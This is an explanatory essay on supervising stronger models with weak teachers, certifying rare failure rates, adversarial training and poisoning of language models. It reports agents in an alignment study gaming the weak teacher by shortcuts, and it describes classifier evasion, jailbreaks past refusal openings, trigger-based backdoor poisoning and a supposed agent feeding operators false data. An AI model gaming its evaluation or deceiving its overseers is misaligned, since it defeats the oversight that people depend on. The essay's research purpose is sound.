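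A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance in programming worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system produced no significant improvement, though the researchers tried only one method and suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew.

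Some agents also bypassed the teacher. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the student choose it. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which would otherwise have looked like successful learning from a weak teacher.

### How far a small model resembles a person

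Small models are a better stand-in for people than randomly flipped labels, because their mistakes depend on the question. But language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they should be much better at predicting human mistakes than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues regard this as one of the two main weaknesses of their experiments. The finding that larger students copy their teachers less may therefore not hold for human teachers. A model that can predict a rater's answer almost perfectly is closer to the student in the test that printed the teacher's answer in the question.

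The other weakness is that the students had probably seen people answer similar questions correctly during pretraining. A model that has to do better than any human expert would have no such examples. The AlexNet test partly addresses this, since the student had learned from unlabelled images and still recovered 42% of the gap. However, the student only had to recognise objects that people recognise easily.

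Small models also make mistakes mainly because they lack ability, whereas many human mistakes come from haste or bias rather than lack of knowledge. Burns and colleagues tested an error with a simple trigger by reversing the labels on the longest questions. Students learned to copy this error much faster than they learned to copy a small model's mistakes. Students probably learn many human biases at a speed between these two, since the biases have recognisable triggers but affect only some judgements.

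Most of these studies measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against their students' judgements, and list this as an open problem. A student that recovers 80% of the gap could still share the teacher's errors on the outputs such a policy would learn to produce.

One of their suggestions is a more direct test of the comparison with people, in which eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models on questions that adults can check. When small models were the teachers, larger students repeated fewer of their mistakes. If larger students repeated more of the children's mistakes, the results so far would be too optimistic about human teachers.

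## Rare failures in very large spaces of behaviour

A student that outperforms its teacher still makes mistakes, and whether they are tolerable depends on the job. A chatbot that recommends a bad film once in 1,000 replies is doing well, but deleting the wrong database once in 1,000 actions is too often for an agent that may take 1,000 actions in a day.

If each action fails with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N actions is

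$$1-(1-r)^N$$

If failures are independent, an agent that fails in 0.1% of its actions has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. An agent with a failure rate of one in a million has a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions, but a 63% chance in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that models receive billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million produces thousands of failures a day.

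The formula overstates the chance of at least one failure when failures come in clusters. Suppose a fault makes every action fail on one day in 1,000, and the agent works perfectly on all other days. Its average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of any failure on a given day is 0.1% instead of 63%, though a day with failures is much worse.

Ordinary training does little about rare failures, because it minimises the average loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the reason models can still produce terrible outputs on a small set of inputs. A reward model that misjudges one pair in 100,000 loses almost no average accuracy, and a training set the size of the Reddit project's would more likely than not contain no such pair.

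### What a clean record certifies

Suppose an agent passes n random trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of this would be about e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn reaches 3. Developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure. If people had judged all 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit project as pass-or-fail trials and found no failures, developers could have been 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 22,000.

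This assumes that the teacher notices every failure. If the teacher misses some, a clean record is weaker evidence:

| Teacher | Clean trials needed to certify one failure in a million |
|---|---|
| Notices every failure | 3 million |
| Misses half of failures at random | 6 million |
| Misses 90% of failures at random | 30 million |
| Always misses one kind of failure | No number is enough for that kind |

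The code reviewer who reads only the first 50 lines belongs in the last row, because even three million programs approved this way would be no evidence about the code after line 50.

False alarms cause a different problem. A 1% error rate is excellent for a human rater, but if the agent fails once in a million trials, it is 10,000 times the failure rate that the developers want to measure. If a teacher wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, three million trials produce about 30,000 false alarms and three real failures. Independent second and third opinions can separate the real failures from the false alarms, but they take extra work.

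More testing is needed when the aim is to avoid even one failure. To keep the chance of any failure in N actions below 1%, the rate per action has to be below 0.01/N. Certifying that takes 300N trials without a failure, which makes the test 300 times as long as the deployment. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, similarly found that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. With the fleets of the time, this meant tens or even hundreds of years. Software engineers had faced the problem earlier. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that the most critical software usually hasn't been rigorously shown to be as dependable as it needs to be.

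### Getting more from each test

One way to estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer samples is to sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model and 1 in 10 under a deliberately unsafe version. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the real model is 1,000 times less likely to produce it, so the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks* reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10,000 to produce one harmful reply on average.

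Another approach is to extrapolate, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model's reply would show some unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled reply did. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and used it to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries. When they predicted the risk of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

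These methods need fewer samples, but someone still has to specify the failure. Jones and colleagues, for example, looked for the word "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. They also assumed that queries in deployment would resemble those in the test, but people trying to break the model have good reason to send different ones.

For a dangerous task with several steps, developers can test each step separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what such a test can guarantee. In their example, an agent must pass four milestones to complete the task, and it fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the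 same guarantee covers only 10 attempts. The guarantee also requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, and the test doesn't check this.

### Few labels and many cases

A large space of behaviour makes rare failures hard to learn about as well as to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives advice on combining any two of 1,000 medicines, which makes 499,500 pairs. People have judged its advice on 100,000 of these pairs, and a random 10% of their judgements are wrong. A learner that treated every pair as a separate problem would reproduce all 10,000 wrong judgements and learn nothing about the other 399,500 pairs.

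A sensible learner groups medicines that work in the same way. With 50 classes of 20 medicines each, there are about 80 judgements for every combination of two different classes, and the random mistakes cancel. This works only if the medicines in a class are alike in the way that matters. A learner that grouped them by pill colour would average unrelated cases.

Even the right grouping can hide an exception. Suppose two classes usually combine safely, but one of the 400 pairs between them is deadly. The chance that anyone judged that pair is only one in five. If someone did and correctly warned about it, the learner would also have about eight mistaken warnings for the same two classes, and the averaging that removes those errors would remove the correct warning too.

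*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a model in which each example is informative about only one of many dimensions, and the wrong labels all push in the same direction. With an average of two examples per dimension, about 14% of dimensions get none, and many others have few or no correct labels to offset a single bad one. For one choice of data distribution, halving a small share of bad labels reduces the damage by about 65% when examples are plentiful in every dimension, but by only 37% when they are scarce.

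Training changes which cases come up, so a certificate from random trials applies only to the policy that was tested. If further training makes some kind of output 1,000 times as likely, failures of that kind can go from one in a million outputs to one in 1,000. A KL penalty like the one in the Reddit project does little to prevent this. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests after each round of training, and the new policy may favour outputs that no teacher has judged.

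### Treating catastrophes separately

When failures are rare, nearly all random tests cover cases where nothing goes wrong. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano proposed searching for failures instead. He defined a catastrophe as an event too bad to allow even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

This framework measures an agent's performance by the probability of a catastrophe and, separately, by the reward the agent earns if none happens. A high reward can't make up for a catastrophe. During training, the developers can consult an *oracle*, which examines a record of what the agent saw and did and decides whether it was catastrophic. The oracle isn't available once the agent is at work, because nobody has time to review each action. But it can judge invented situations during training, so the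 agent can learn from catastrophes that never happened.

With unlimited computing power, developers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add a record of what happened to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and repeat until the search finds nothing. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent is a competent learner and some safe policy exists. In practice the search would take far too long, so a second system, the *adversary*, has to guess which situations will make the agent fail, and it earns a reward when it succeeds. This is a form of *adversarial training*.

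The oracle is a teacher, and its random errors do less harm here than its systematic ones. If it misses half of all catastrophes at random, the adversary can find others of the same kind, and the oracle will probably catch one of them. If it never recognises some kind of catastrophe, the adversary gets no reward for finding one and learns to search for other kinds instead. Christiano suggested using a human judge for weak systems and, for stronger ones, a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

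When the essay reappeared on an online forum in 2019, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the effort was necessary. He argued that a *corrigible* agent, meaning roughly one that tries to help its overseers and accepts correction, would know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it were not very capable. Wei Dai replied that developers may need this kind of training to get a corrigible agent, because without it they could end up with one that looks corrigible in training and does something harmful after deployment. Shah agreed. Dai's reply is convincing because developers can only judge that an agent is cooperative from a limited number of trials, so that judgement can't replace evidence about rare cases.

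Shah's second point was that the oracle has to decide whether the agent should have known better, which is harder than deciding whether something terrible happened. An agent can cause harm that it had no way to foresee, and one that tried to prevent every conceivable disaster would have little time for its job.

### The attempt to build a filter that never fails

Christiano also proposed the first substantial test of the idea on language models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately simple example of a catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to each short piece of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt.

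The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to detect. GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce thousands more. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would make the classifier less likely to flag the text. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data.

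After this training, attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time per successful attack, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time per successful attack, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The last row comes from 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. One of the intermediate classifiers missed three of these. It missed so few largely because it used a very strict threshold, blocking anything it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. As a result, it also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the first model could try again.

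Even after people had labelled 100,000 examples at least twice each, the test was too small to show whether adversarial training had made ordinary failures rarer. A tenfold improvement would typically have reduced the misses from two to none, and chance alone could easily have done the same.

A few months later, Daniel Ziegler published a reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had hoped for a system that never failed as far as they could tell, but they fell well short, and failures still turned up in random samples. In about 40 minutes, a colleague found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Ziegler regretted the positive tone of the team's original announcement.

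He gave several reasons for the result. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before, so the classifier never trained on the worst failures. The team had updated it only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. It was also a small model that often didn't understand the text.

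Ziegler thought that future experiments should study catastrophes that require competence. A weak model can overlook an injury by accident, but it can't accidentally hack into a data centre and feed its operators false data. A model skilled enough to do that should also be able to learn not to. This is a reasonable ground for optimism about the agent, but it doesn't help with the oracle, because operators who receive false data will see nothing wrong and would rate the behaviour highly.

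Researchers have since applied adversarial training mainly to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this has made models more robust, but that tests can miss the remaining weaknesses. A model that starts every reply to a harmful request with a refusal looks safe in testing. But if an attacker gets it past the opening, it may continue with the harmful answer, because it has never learned to stop partway. The paper's method trains the model to recover from unsafe openings it produced under attack.

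*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning. It collects replies from a model that misbehaves and starts some training episodes partway through them, so the policy has to recover from situations it would hardly ever reach by itself. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier methods for generating attacks that all lead to much the same harmful behaviour, and tries to make the attacks more varied. Ziegler also complained about this lack of variety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that adversarial training and other techniques can reduce failure rates, but none can yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

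### 250 documents among millions

An experiment on deliberate sabotage suggests that a common measure of data quality, the share of the data that is wrong, can be the wrong one to use. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model write gibberish whenever it sees a trigger phrase. They trained models from scratch on text that included a few such documents, each of which began normally and then contained the trigger followed by gibberish.

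With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Fine-tuning a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger produced a similar pattern. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

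A likely explanation is that the clean documents never contained the trigger, so they provided no evidence about what should follow it. Every document with the trigger was poisoned, however large the rest of the collection was. The relevant error rate is the share of wrong labels among the cases that the learner treats as alike.

This would also explain why the overall share of poisoned text matters more when there is no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models favour one of two named entities by planting comments in public discussions. In the smallest model, the preference shifted by 3 percentage points when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Ordinary web pages presumably mention the same entities and counteract the planted comments. Halder and colleagues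 also found that damage to a model's general quality grew steadily with the share of corrupted text.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a more complicated attack on AI agents that poisoned up to 0.01% of the data had almost no effect after later training. The gibberish attack needed a far smaller share than 0.01%. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

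Adding clean data can even make a failure more frequent. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they tested the network on those four digits with a patch added, it answered "7" only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without these clean images, the network could fit the wrong labels by learning to label the digits 0 to 4 as "7". The clean images ruled that out, leaving the patch as the only explanation for the wrong labels.

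Neither the share nor the number of bad examples predicts this result, since the number stayed at 500 while the share fell. The choice of bad examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset made a model misbehave up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% led to only 20%.

### How honest mistakes differ from poison

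A saboteur picks a trigger that appears nowhere else and attaches the same response to it every time. Honest mistakes have no such trigger or consistent response. They fall on ordinary cases, where many correct labels contradict them, so 250 scattered misclicks in a million comparisons would have no noticeable effect.

However, an honest systematic error on a rare subject can have the same structure as an attack. Suppose 250 of a million comparisons concern one unusual medicine, and the raters all relied on the same outdated leaflet. Every label about that medicine is wrong, though these are only 0.025% of all the labels. The more accurate the other labels are, the more clearly a good learner can distinguish this medicine as an exception. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, since they planted documents and example answers rather than preference comparisons. They note that studies of poisoned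 preference data have mostly reported the share of bad data without varying the amount of clean data.

Honest errors are easier to find in one respect, because raters' mistakes concern things that people actually ask about, while an attacker chooses a trigger that no ordinary user will type. Developers can therefore list subjects in advance and test each one. With 300 trials without a failure on each of 1,000 subjects, they can certify a failure rate below about 1% on any one subject. If they drew the same 300,000 trials at random, they could certify a much lower average rate, but they would have only a 26% chance of including even one question on a subject that comes up once in a million requests. Testing by subject finds the error about the medicine only if someone puts the medicine on the list and the people judging the answers have a newer leaflet.
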